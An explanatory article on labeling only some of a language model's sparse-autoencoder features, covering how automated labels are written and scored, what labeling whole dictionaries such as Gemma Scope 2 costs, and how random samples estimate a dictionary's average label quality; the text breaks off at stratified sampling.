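# Labeling only some of a model's features: random samples, priority lists and explanations on request

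## How features get their labels, and why anyone would label them all

Selective feature labeling means writing natural-language descriptions for only some of a language model's internal features. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a neural network's behavior through its internal parts. Researchers split a model's internal activity into components called features, then have a second language model write a short description, or label, for each. The number of features ranges from a few hundred to millions. Labeling them all takes money and computing time, and many research questions concern only a handful, so people have found ways to label fewer.

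### From activations to a dictionary

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a long vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. Labeling the individual units, or neurons, behind those numbers mostly fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which a network has more things to represent than it has neurons and stores each as its own combination of neurons. The combinations interfere with each other only a little because any one of those things seldom comes up.

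A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer vector *f* that is mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds *x* from *f*. In the notation of Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here *W_e* and *W_d* are weight matrices, the *b* terms are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *f* is one feature. Its value is how strongly the feature fires on the current token, and the matching column of *W_d* is the feature's direction in the model's activations. Training minimizes

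$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes the total amount of firing, which pushes most entries of *f* to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between the two. Without the second term, the SAE could more or less copy *x* through, because *f* is longer than *x*, and nobody would learn anything about the model. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that, for SAEs in general, sparsity means the rebuilt vector never quite matches the original.

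An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it learns for one place in a model, and the person who trains the SAE chooses its size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a single layer of 512 neurons. Larger dictionaries include features for rarer things, such as one that responds to the abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* inside citations and fires on 0.02% of tokens. They also split broad features into narrow ones. The researchers saw hundreds of features for the word "the", including separate ones for physics and mathematics texts. They suspect that asking for the correct number of features may not be a well-posed question.

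A bigger model has more features to label, since each place in the network needs its own dictionary. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, has 42 layers, so one dictionary of 131,072 features at each layer comes to about 5.5 million features.

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations it is given. Both work through a few active features. An SAE feature therefore describes something present in the model's state, while a transcoder feature describes part of what the layer computes. This makes transcoders useful for attribution graphs, which map how features led to a particular output. The difference hardly matters for labeling, and Han and colleagues ran the same procedure on a transcoder for Qwen3-4B and on SAEs for two other models.

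### One feature through the pipeline

Training gives a feature a number and a direction but no name. Someone has to work out what it is about by looking at when it fires. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed that GPT-4 could attempt this for the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that does it for SAE features. An example feature from their paper shows the steps.

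They first ran 10 million tokens of a public text corpus through the model in chunks of 256 tokens and recorded where each feature fired and how strongly. The example feature fired in passages such as "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility".

Many features drop out at this point for lack of evidence. In the 131,072-feature dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of features per layer fired no more than 200 times in the whole sample, and 15% never fired. With a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, those shares fell to 15% and 1%. So some of the features that look dead are only rare, or rare in the text that was sampled.

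A language model called the explainer then writes the label. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They gave it 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with delimiters around the tokens on which the feature fired and the activation strengths listed underneath, and told it to describe the common pattern concisely. For the example feature, it wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and added that these often indicate a return, a reversal or a shift. Passages of 32 tokens are too short to clearly show a feature that tracks something over several paragraphs, and the researchers left such features for later work.

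The choice of the 40 passages affects the label a good deal. One feature fires most strongly on the idea of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given only the strongest passages, the explainer produced a label for that idea alone. Given passages from the whole range of strengths, it produced a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and Buffy the television character, and that predicted the feature's firing more accurately (0.93 against 0.74 on the detection score below). For a feature about food, the strongest passages worked better. They led to a label about food that scored 0.89, while the full range led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. Sampling across the range gives better labels on average, but not for every feature.

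Last, a language model called the scorer tests the label. It is given the label and a fresh set of passages, and must predict from the label alone where the feature fires. For the example feature, the passages about returning and retreating are mixed with others about frozen pizzas and a baritone. In their experiments on pipeline settings, Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages on which the feature fires, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 100 on which it does not.

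What the scorer has to do with the passages defines the score:

- **Detection** asks, for each whole passage, whether the feature fires anywhere in it. The score is the scorer's accuracy, so guessing gives about 0.5.
- **Fuzzing** shows passages with certain tokens marked and asks whether the marks are right. Guessing again gives about 0.5.
- **Simulation**, the older method from Bills and colleagues, asks for a predicted strength on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths and the real ones.

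Of the two newer tests, detection is less strict about location, since the scorer doesn't have to find the exact token, while fuzzing is less strict about context. One Gemma feature with the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognize the right sort of verb once it was marked, but the label was too vague about which texts contain it. Simulation is stricter than both. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because simulation required the scorer to identify which part of each address activates the feature. Simulation also needs at least five times as many tokens, which is why large labeling runs tend to avoid it.

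For Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored about 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. This is well above the scores for random labels (0.51 on both) and for labels of an SAE with random, untrained weights (0.55 and 0.54). However, a quarter of labels scored 0.63 or less on detection. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with human ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59), though the ratings covered only 81 labels.

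Neurons did much worse under the original method. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons Bills and colleagues labeled reached a simulation score of 0.8. They also object to the whole approach because the scorer is itself an opaque language model, so a high score may reflect a good label or just a scorer that is good at spotting patterns.

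All of these scores concern the text on which a feature fires, but some features are easier to understand by their effect on what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs; its detection score is 0.6. They label such features by strengthening them artificially and describing what the model then writes. Features with poor fuzzing scores did slightly better on this output-based test than features with good ones, so a low score on input text is weak grounds for calling a feature meaningless.

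### The case for labeling everything

The practical reason to label every feature in a dictionary is that the labels form an index. Neuronpedia, a public website, stores labels for the features of many open models, and Paulo and colleagues worked with it to release labels for whole dictionaries. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) turns the 16,384 labeled features of one Gemma dictionary into a map that anyone can search for a concept. A large part of the map covers programming and code, a pattern that would be hard to notice by looking up features one at a time.

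Other programs can use an index too. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) describes a step in which a language model reads the stored Neuronpedia labels of candidate features and picks those relevant to safety, using a list of categories that includes deception, privacy leakage and refusals. This filter takes little compute, but it carries over any mistakes in the labels because the model judges each feature by its description.

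An index also helps people who don't know what they are looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be a poor tool for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind, but an especially good one for finding concepts they don't. If they are right, this favors broad labeling, because a list of features to label first has to start from someone's idea of what matters.

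The more ambitious argument for labeling every feature concerns safety. Anthropic researchers argued in their 2022 work on toy models of superposition that if one could list all of a model's features, one could make claims about everything the model might do. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes this approach, which came to be called enumerative safety. A model passes if all its features are safe and desirable for the task, and fails if some are harmful or have unknown behavior. An unlabeled feature has unknown behavior, so a model could never pass if only some of its features were labeled.

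*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives a safety argument for labeling every feature. Ordinary testing measures average performance over some distribution of inputs, but people who worry about safety want to know that a model will never lie or manipulate, even on inputs nobody has tried. A complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", and so a way to reason about all of a model's behavior at once. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative, and says it depends on solving both superposition and the problem of scale. He also worries about having AI systems do the labeling, because people would then have to trust the model doing the auditing.

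By itself, an alarming feature label is little evidence that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, reports features for unsafe code, bias, sycophancy, deception, power seeking and dangerous information. The researchers say that the existence of these features alone should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that their work does not show any feature to be useful for safety. This seems right, since a model needs some representation of scams to recognize one. A narrower claim, such as "no deception feature influences the answers this model gives to users", would be more useful. Supporting it takes evidence about when features fire and what they affect, which a list of labels does not supply.

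Enumeration also needs a complete set of features, which current dictionaries don't provide. Bricken and colleagues kept finding more and rarer features as they enlarged their dictionaries, and concluded that they had not found all the features in even a one-layer model. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct has no feature, so no label could cover it. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that models probably aren't made of such features in the strong sense, although weaker versions of the idea probably hold. Labeling every feature in a current dictionary would therefore not provide the safety guarantee, even if it were free. Building an index is a better reason to label them all, because an index with gaps is still useful.

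### Three ways to label fewer features

Somebody who has just trained an SAE, or who has to choose between two, needs an average measure of how good a dictionary is, not a label for every feature. They can draw features at random, label and score those, and use the average score as an estimate for the whole dictionary. Paulo and colleagues compared prompts, numbers of examples and sampling methods on a testbed of just over 500 features. Bricken and colleagues had a person score a random set by hand, with a 14-point rubric that covers how well an interpretation fits both the tokens on which a feature fires and the words it makes more likely. The estimate gives no information about any particular feature outside the sample, which is a serious limit if the worry is one rare and dangerous feature.

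An average doesn't help a researcher find what drives a behavior. Prioritized labeling ranks features by their relevance to that question and labels only the top of the list. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* the Anthropic team selected some features by their estimated effect on the model's output, which helped them identify features that contribute to Sonnet's refusals of harmful requests. But the ranking depends on the prompts used to produce it, so a feature that stays at zero on all of them won't make the list, however important it is elsewhere.

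On-demand labeling writes a feature's label when a person comes across the feature in a tool or a program flags it, then stores the label for next time. It depends on somebody noticing the feature, but with only one feature to explain, it is practical to run experiments. The system that Han and colleagues built drafts several explanations, writes test sentences for each, runs them through the model, and revises the explanations according to whether the feature fires. Neuronpedia's label for one Qwen3-4B feature described English contractions with "n't" in general. Neither "won't" nor "don't" activated the feature when the system tested them, so it narrowed the label to the ending of "can't".

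## What it costs to label every feature

The case for labeling fewer features depends partly on the cost of labeling all of them, which has fallen a lot. Writing labels for every feature in even a very large dictionary now costs at most a few hundred dollars. Testing those labels costs more than ten times as much, and the largest public releases contain thousands of dictionaries.

### The formula

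Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, with one price for input and a higher one for output. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a study of labels written in a structured pattern language, works out the cost of one label from these prices and from the length of the explainer's prompt and answer. Adding the scorer's tokens and multiplying by the number of features gives the whole bill:

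$$C = N \left[ P_{\mathrm{in}} (E_{\mathrm{in}} + S_{\mathrm{in}}) + P_{\mathrm{out}} (E_{\mathrm{out}} + S_{\mathrm{out}}) \right]$$

*N* is the number of features, and the two *P* terms are the prices of an input token and an output token. The *E* terms are the numbers of tokens that the explainer reads and writes for one feature, and the *S* terms are the same numbers for the scorer. To get *N*, multiply the width of a dictionary by the number of layers, the number of places in each layer that have a dictionary, and the number of versions of the model. If a place has several dictionaries of different widths or sparsity, each adds its features to the total.

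Most of the cost of writing labels is for input, because the labels are short. In 2024 EleutherAI, whose pipeline Paulo and colleagues describe, measured an average of 963 tokens in and 30 tokens out per label. The choice of explainer affects the cost much more than the format of the prompt does. *Semantic Regexes* puts the cost of labeling one public set of GPT-2 features at about $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o, while three labeling methods that all used GPT-4o mini ranged only from $54 to $68.

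Running a corpus through the model to collect example texts also takes computing time, but one pass collects examples for every feature in a dictionary, so labeling fewer features saves little of that time.

### Scoring costs more than writing the labels

Paulo and colleagues estimated what it takes to score a label on 100 passages. The dollar figures are for 100,000 features.

| Scoring method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
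|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cost scales with the number of passages per feature. The researchers' experiments used 200, so a run with that many would cost about twice as much.

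Most of the scorer's input is the same in every call. It gets five passages at a time, so 100 passages take 20 calls. A fuzzing call has about 980 input tokens, of which about 710 are instructions and worked examples. Many providers discount repeated input; Google, for example, charges a tenth of the normal price. If a provider applied a discount that large to prompts this short, the input cost of fuzzing would fall by about 65%. The figures in the table don't include this discount.

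Simulation has two rows because the cheaper method needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its own prompt, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't release. Simulation with Claude therefore has to run token by token. The researchers think the fair comparison is between fuzzing with Llama and simulation with Claude. The two models give similar fuzzing scores, so there is little reason to pay for Claude there, but Claude's simulation scores are higher on average. With those choices, scoring 100,000 features costs $676 with fuzzing and $219,100 with simulation.

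An even cheaper method uses a small embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to check whether a label lies closer to passages on which the feature fires than to other passages. It costs about $50 per 100,000 features, but its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues suggest using it to separate clearly bad labels from good ones, which seems reasonable given the low correlation.

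Writing the labels costs much less than any of this except embedding. Paulo and colleagues put it at $200 per million features, or $20 per 100,000, which looks too low by their own numbers. The explainer's 40 passages total 1,280 tokens of example text per feature, or 1.28 billion tokens for a million features. The Llama column in the table implies a price of about 34 cents per million tokens, so the example text alone would cost about $440. Instructions, activation strengths and the label itself would add to that. For the total to be $200, the price would have to be below 16 cents per million tokens.

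Still, $200 per million features is the right order of magnitude for a cheap explainer. EleutherAI's figure for GPT-4o mini was $160, with a somewhat shorter prompt. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports costs that work out to about $180 per million for ordinary one-step labeling with the same model. Even if the true figure is $440 or somewhat more, writing the labels costs far less than testing them, since detection, the cheaper of the two standard tests, costs $5,880 per million.

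*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a similar split in practice. Running this pipeline on 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B cost about $50, of which $5 was for writing labels and $45 for scoring them. That is about 9 cents per feature, far above the Llama 70B prices in the table. At that rate, labeling and scoring a dictionary of 131,072 features would cost about $12,000.

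### What has become cheaper since 2024

EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

The new figures probably leave out most of the scoring. EleutherAI's cost breakdown for Claude gives $3,400 per million features to write labels and $2,540 to score them, but the scoring figure covers only five passages per feature. For 1.5 million features, the two steps add up to about $8,900. This is close to the headline $8,500, which suggests that the headline figure also covers only five passages. EleutherAI's own experiments tested each label on 70 passages. A single test with Claude on that many passages would bring the total for 1.5 million features to about $58,000.

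The comparison with older methods is more reliable, because the simulation figure in the same breakdown also covers five passages. Simulation with Claude cost $96,000 per million features, about 38 times as much as detection or fuzzing, so most of the fall in cost came from replacing simulation with these tests.

Cheaper tokens have also lowered the cost of labeling, though not for every model. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, listed Llama 3.3 70B in early 2026 at 10 cents per million input tokens and 32 cents per million output tokens. Paulo and colleagues' table implies a price of 34 cents, so the same work costs about a third as much. Small closed models haven't become cheaper per token. EleutherAI's figures imply about 15 cents per million input tokens for GPT-4o mini in July 2024. Google lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 25 cents for input and $1.50 for output, or half that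 for work submitted in batches. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* gives the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model of its generation, as 20 cents for input and $1.20 for output from July 30, 2026. These models are almost certainly better than GPT-4o mini, so the same money buys a better model but not more labels.

Any cost estimate also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI cut Luna's price by roughly 80%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), so the same labeling run would have cost about five times as much a month earlier. By contrast, Google's price list shows Gemini 3.7 Flash doubling in price on January 1, 2027.

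### The bill for a current set of dictionaries

Gemma Scope 2 is a good test case for labeling every feature because it is large and public. Google DeepMind released it in 2025 for the Gemma 3 family of open models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) lists SAEs for three places in every layer, and two variants of transcoder. Each comes in two widths, about 16,000 and 262,000 features, and at two levels of sparsity, with separate versions for the base model and the model trained to follow instructions.

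The five models have 188 layers in total, so this comes to about 7,500 dictionaries and just over a billion features. These totals exclude the extra dictionaries at four layers of each model, some with a million features, and the multi-layer dictionaries.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, 100,000 features would cost about $56 to label and $790 to score. This assumes that the explainer reads 2,500 tokens per feature (the 1,280 tokens of example text plus instructions and activation strengths) and writes 50. It also assumes that the scorer runs detection and fuzzing on 100 passages each, at the token counts Paulo and colleagues give.

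| Coverage | Features | Labels only | Labels and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one dictionary of 262,144 | 262,144 | $150 | $2,200 |
| Gemma 2 9B, one dictionary of 131,072 at every layer | 5.5 million | $3,100 | $47,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B, one dictionary of 262,144 at every layer | 16.3 million | $9,100 | $138,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B, all of its every-layer dictionaries, base version | 173 million | $97,000 | $1.5 million |
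| All five Gemma 3 models, all every-layer dictionaries, both versions | 1.05 billion | $590,000 | $8.9 million |

Using Llama 3.3 70B at its early 2026 price would roughly halve these figures. The total for the Gemma 2 9B row would be about $22,000, compared with about $74,000 at Llama's 2024 price. A real run would also skip features with too little text to work from, which could save some money.

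Anyone with a small research budget can afford to label every feature in one dictionary. A funded group can afford labels for one dictionary at every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, but most academic teams can't afford to score them all. Labeling every feature in the release would probably cost more than it is worth to anyone, and few people need it. For work on a particular behavior, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the dictionaries of 262,000 features at a handful of layers. For attribution graphs, it suggests that dictionaries of 16,000 features may be the better choice, because wider ones can need a very large amount of compute.

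These estimates could be too low because they leave out any reasoning the model does before it answers. Google bills reasoning as output, and scoring one feature on both tests takes 40 calls. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 500 tokens of reasoning per call would add 3 cents per feature and roughly quadruple the bill.

Unclear features can also cost more to label than clear ones. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a language model to judge each feature of an SAE on a model that predicts protein structures. An early estimate from the project understated the judge's output by a factor of 2.2 because it was based on a run with easily interpreted features. The judge answers briefly on those, but on ambiguous features it writes until it reaches the length limit. Budgeting for a whole dictionary from a small batch of good features would produce an underestimate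 for the same reason.

### Reasons to select anyway

Scoring is the most obvious reason to label only some features. A researcher can write every label for $150 but may not want to spend another $2,000 to find out which ones are right, especially if they only need to know whether the dictionary is good on average. Scoring 1,000 randomly chosen features costs about $8. The researcher could publish the labels unscored, but some would be little better than guesses, and users couldn't tell which.

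Better explainers also cost more. GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model, costs ten times as much per token as Luna, so labels for the 16.3 million features in the Gemma 3 27B row would cost about $91,000. The extra expense may not be worthwhile for ordinary features. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored about the same as Llama's and a human's, though their prompts were not tuned for Claude. Spending more is easier to justify for the long-range features that 32-token passages miss. Passages of 256 tokens would multiply the example text by eight, and the researchers expect that using longer passages would require either fewer examples or a much more powerful explainer.

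The price rises even faster when an explainer tests its own guesses. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* uses 13 calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature, which costs 34 times as much as one-step labeling. That comes to $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini and less than $0.13 with the most capable models. Labeling 300 features would cost under $40 even with the most capable models, so there is little reason to save money on a short list, such as part of an attribution graph. Labeling all 16.3 million features would cost about $98,000 with GPT-4o mini and as much as $2 million with the most capable models.

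In the protein project, judging all 2,048 features of one dictionary would cost roughly $420, or about 20 cents each. Judging only the features that reappear in independently trained dictionaries would cost $43. In a trial on 141 features, this filter cut the cost per find from $1.69 to $0.33, though the saving is uncertain with so few features. The costs imply that the filter also reduced the number of finds to about 9, from 17 when all 141 features were judged. These figures don't include the cost of training the extra dictionaries.

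A label also has a short useful life, because it belongs to one dictionary and a new model needs new dictionaries. Some labels may be reusable. McDougall and colleagues made the dictionaries for their instruction-following models by continuing to train the ones for the base models, and they expect most features to survive this. Someone would still have to check that a feature fires on the same things before carrying its label over. Public indexes usually cover only some of the available dictionaries. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at a width of 131,072, for instance, *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) identifies the release with one particular sparsity as the one with Neuronpedia labels.

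The labels in an index can change too. According to *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), Neuronpedia's default labeler in May 2026 was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the cheaper models on the market. The site can replace a label at any time and doesn't give labels dates or versions, so the researchers published their own saved copies for others to check against. When a better explainer appears, the index's owner can either pay to label everything again or leave users with the old labels.

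Finally, people can't read this many labels. At ten seconds each, the 16.3 million labels for Gemma 3 27B would take one person more than 22 years of full-time work. A language model could read them all and pass on the interesting ones, for about $100 in input tokens with Luna. But a person would see only what the model picked based on unchecked labels, so features would still be selected, just after labeling instead of before.

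## Judging a dictionary from a random sample of its features

A random sample of a few hundred features usually estimates a dictionary's average label score to within about 0.01. A dictionary of a million features needs a sample hardly larger than a dictionary of 16,000 does. It is harder to decide which features to sample from and to work out what a high average means.

### The usual procedure

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, introduced the version that comes closest to a standard. SAEBench is a suite of eight measures for comparing SAEs, and one of them is a labeling test with these steps:

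1. Run 2 million tokens from the Pile, a public text corpus, through the model in passages of 128 tokens, and record where each feature fires.
2. Set aside the dead features, which don't fire, and draw 1,000 of the others at random.
3. Have the explainer label each one from the passages on which it fires most strongly, plus some others picked with probability proportional to strength.
4. Run a detection test on each label, with GPT-4o mini as scorer and 14 shuffled passages: two of the strongest, two picked in proportion to strength and ten at random.
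5. Average the 1,000 scores.

On a dictionary of 16,000 features this takes about nine minutes with one graphics card.

The mix of passages in step 4 determines the score a scorer would get by always answering "no". Most features almost never fire on a random passage, so this scorer would get about 10 of the 14 right, or 0.71. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the feature fired on half the passages, so the same scorer would get 0.5. A SAEBench score of 0.84 therefore can't be compared directly with a detection score of 0.74 from their pipeline.

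A report of the mean should also give a confidence interval, the share of the dictionary that was eligible for sampling, and a measure of spread, such as the share of features scoring below a cutoff. A sample of 1,000 features estimates that last share fairly well. If a quarter of the sampled labels score below the cutoff, the share in the whole dictionary is probably between 22% and 28%.

### How many features to draw

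Suppose the scores of individual features have a standard deviation *s*, and the sample has *n* features. The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of the scores has variance *ns²*. Dividing the sum by *n* to get the mean divides its variance by *n²*, which leaves *s²/n*. The standard error of the mean is therefore *s/√n*. The size of the dictionary, *N*, enters only because nobody draws the same feature twice, which shrinks the error a little:

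$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

For a 95% interval of plus or minus *h*, set 1.96 standard errors equal to *h* and solve for *n*:

$$n_0 = \left(\frac{1.96\, s}{h}\right)^2, \qquad n = \frac{n_0}{1 + (n_0 - 1)/N}$$

The second formula corrects for *N*, which the first omits, but the correction matters only when the sample is a sizable part of the dictionary.

The remaining unknown is *s*. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench labeling test five times, with a different random seed each time, on one SAE with 65,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The five means averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. If all of that variation comes from the draw of features, *s* is 0.004 × √1,000, or about 0.126. An interval of ±0.01 then requires about 610 features.

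| Features in the dictionary | Sample for ±0.02 | Sample for ±0.01 | Sample for ±0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 142 | 470 | 1,114 |
| 16,384 | 151 | 588 | 2,124 |
| 131,072 | 152 | 607 | 2,395 |
| 1,048,576 | 152 | 610 | 2,434 |

A sample of 610 features is about 0.06% of the largest dictionary. At the GPT-5.6 Luna prices used earlier, labeling and scoring the sample would cost about $5. Halving the interval takes four times as many features, so it would cost about four times as much.

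The figure of 0.126 is rough, since a standard deviation estimated from only five runs is imprecise. Chanin puts the true value anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times his estimate, so the requirement of 610 could be as low as 220 or more than 5,000. A better estimate of *s* is the standard deviation of the 1,000 individual scores that each run produces, which is accurate to within about 5%. Anyone running the test can compute it from their own scores.

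Each feature's score is also noisy, because it depends on only 14 passages. If the scorer's answers were independent, equally good features would still have scores with a standard deviation of about 0.10. Real differences between features would then account for a standard deviation of only about 0.08. So SAEBench scores probably vary more than label quality does, and some features scored badly by chance.

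For estimating a mean, though, 14 is a sensible number. The best number of passages per feature balances the cost of a new label against the cost of another passage:

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\mathrm{label}}}{c_{\mathrm{passage}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{within}}^2}{\sigma_{\mathrm{between}}^2}}$$

Here σ_within is the noise in a single answer and σ_between is the real spread between features. With Luna, one label costs about as much as running detection on 15 passages, and the noise variance of a single answer is about 19 times the variance between features, which gives about 17 passages per feature. Paulo and colleagues use 100 or 200, far more than needed to estimate an average score, but that many make sense for anyone who wants to trust the score of a particular label.

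### Comparing two dictionaries

People mostly run this test to choose between SAEs, and the difference between two mean scores is noisier than either one. Because the variances add, its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single run. Chanin multiplies this by 2.78, the cutoff for a 95% test when the standard deviation is estimated from only five runs, and gets a threshold of 3.93 standard deviations. For the labeling test, this threshold is 0.016, so two SAEs that score 0.839 and 0.850 on one run each are effectively tied.

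If the standard deviation were known exactly, the threshold would fall to about 0.011. Repeating the test also lowers the threshold. With three runs per SAE, Chanin's formula gives 2.27 standard deviations, or about 0.009. His text puts the multiplier at roughly 1.6, which is right only if the standard deviation is known exactly. A researcher planning an experiment would need more features than these thresholds suggest, about 2,500 from each dictionary for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.01.

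Some of the noise comes from the language models rather than from the random choice of features. To separate the two sources, Chanin ran a second version of the test that used the same 1,000 features in all five runs.

| SAE | Random features: mean | Standard deviation | Same features: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 features | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.846 | 0.002 |
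| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 features | 0.820 | 0.003 | 0.829 | 0.003 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 features | 0.868 | 0.003 | 0.867 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 features | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0.858 | 0.003 |

For the first SAE, the draw of features accounts for about three quarters of the variance and the language models for the rest. The second row would imply that the draw adds nothing, which can't be right if features differ at all. The split is only approximate because it comes from five runs and figures rounded to three decimals. Noise from the language models is clearly not negligible, but it also averages out over features, so the sample sizes above still hold.

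Using a fixed set of features makes repeated runs agree more closely, but it doesn't make them more accurate. The fixed set for the 65,000-feature SAE scores 0.007 above the random draws, and rerunning the same set would not reveal that. A fixed set suits comparisons of two explainers or two prompts on one dictionary, because a feature that is hard to describe is hard for both. It doesn't work for comparing two dictionaries, since feature 500 in one has no particular relation to feature 500 in the other. Chanin suggests that researchers look for reproducible selections that carry over from one training run to the next.

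Scores from different setups aren't comparable, even for the same SAE. In another experiment, Chanin tested the 16,000-feature SAE with 200 random features instead of 1,000. The standard deviation rose to 0.010, roughly as the formula predicts, but the mean fell from 0.820 to 0.790. He attributes the gap to the smaller configuration. But a smaller sample should make the mean noisier without biasing it, and the 0.03 drop is about five standard errors, so something else in the setup probably differed.

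Even a very precise estimate describes only one SAE, while most claims are about a way of training SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one architecture with three random seeds each and ran the SAEBench measures on all of them. Only seven of the 34 measures separated the variants by more than chance would, and the labeling score was not among them. For most of the measures, the random seed and when in training he took the snapshot mattered more than the variant. Showing that one training method gives more interpretable features therefore requires several SAEs trained with each method, not just more features from a single SAE.

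### Which features can enter the draw

The average covers only features that fire often enough in the sampled text to be labeled and tested. A feature that never fires gives the explainer nothing to describe, and one that fires three times has too few examples for both the label and the test.

The number of features that drop out depends on passage length as well as on the corpus. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of Gemma 2 9B features were silent over 10 million tokens in passages of 256 tokens. The share fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs. So about 13,000 of the 131,072 features in each dictionary look dead only with the shorter passages, perhaps because some features need several hundred tokens of earlier text before they can fire. SAEBench is stricter than either setting, with 2 million tokens in passages of 128. A feature that fires on one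 token in a million would fire about ten times in Paulo and colleagues' sample but only about twice in SAEBench's.

The resulting bias can be much larger than the sampling error. Suppose that 30% of a dictionary's features fall below the cutoff and the eligible features average 0.839. If the excluded features would have scored 0.71, the same as always answering "no", the average for the whole dictionary would be about 0.80. The difference is about nine times the standard error of a 1,000-feature sample, and sampling more eligible features wouldn't reduce it.

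The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because rare features are often narrow, like the one for *PLOS ONE*, and narrow features may be easier to describe. To find out, researchers could run more text through the model, sample the features that newly become eligible, and compare their scores with those of the features that were already eligible.

Eligibility also distorts comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes. With a cutoff of 200 firings, Paulo and colleagues lose 30% of features at a width of 131,072 but about 10% at 16,000. A comparison of the two averages would leave out a much larger part of the wider dictionary. Reporting the eligible share next to each average would show readers how much of each dictionary it covers.

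### Sampling by firing rate

A uniform sample contains few features from any small group. If a researcher cares about the rarest 10% of eligible features, a uniform sample of 600 will include about 60 of them. With *s* at 0.126, the interval for that group alone would be about ±0.03.

Stratified sampling, a standard technique in surveys, fixes this by splitting the features into bands by firing rate and drawing a set number from each. The estimate for the whole dictionary weights each band's mean by the share of features it holds, *W_b*:

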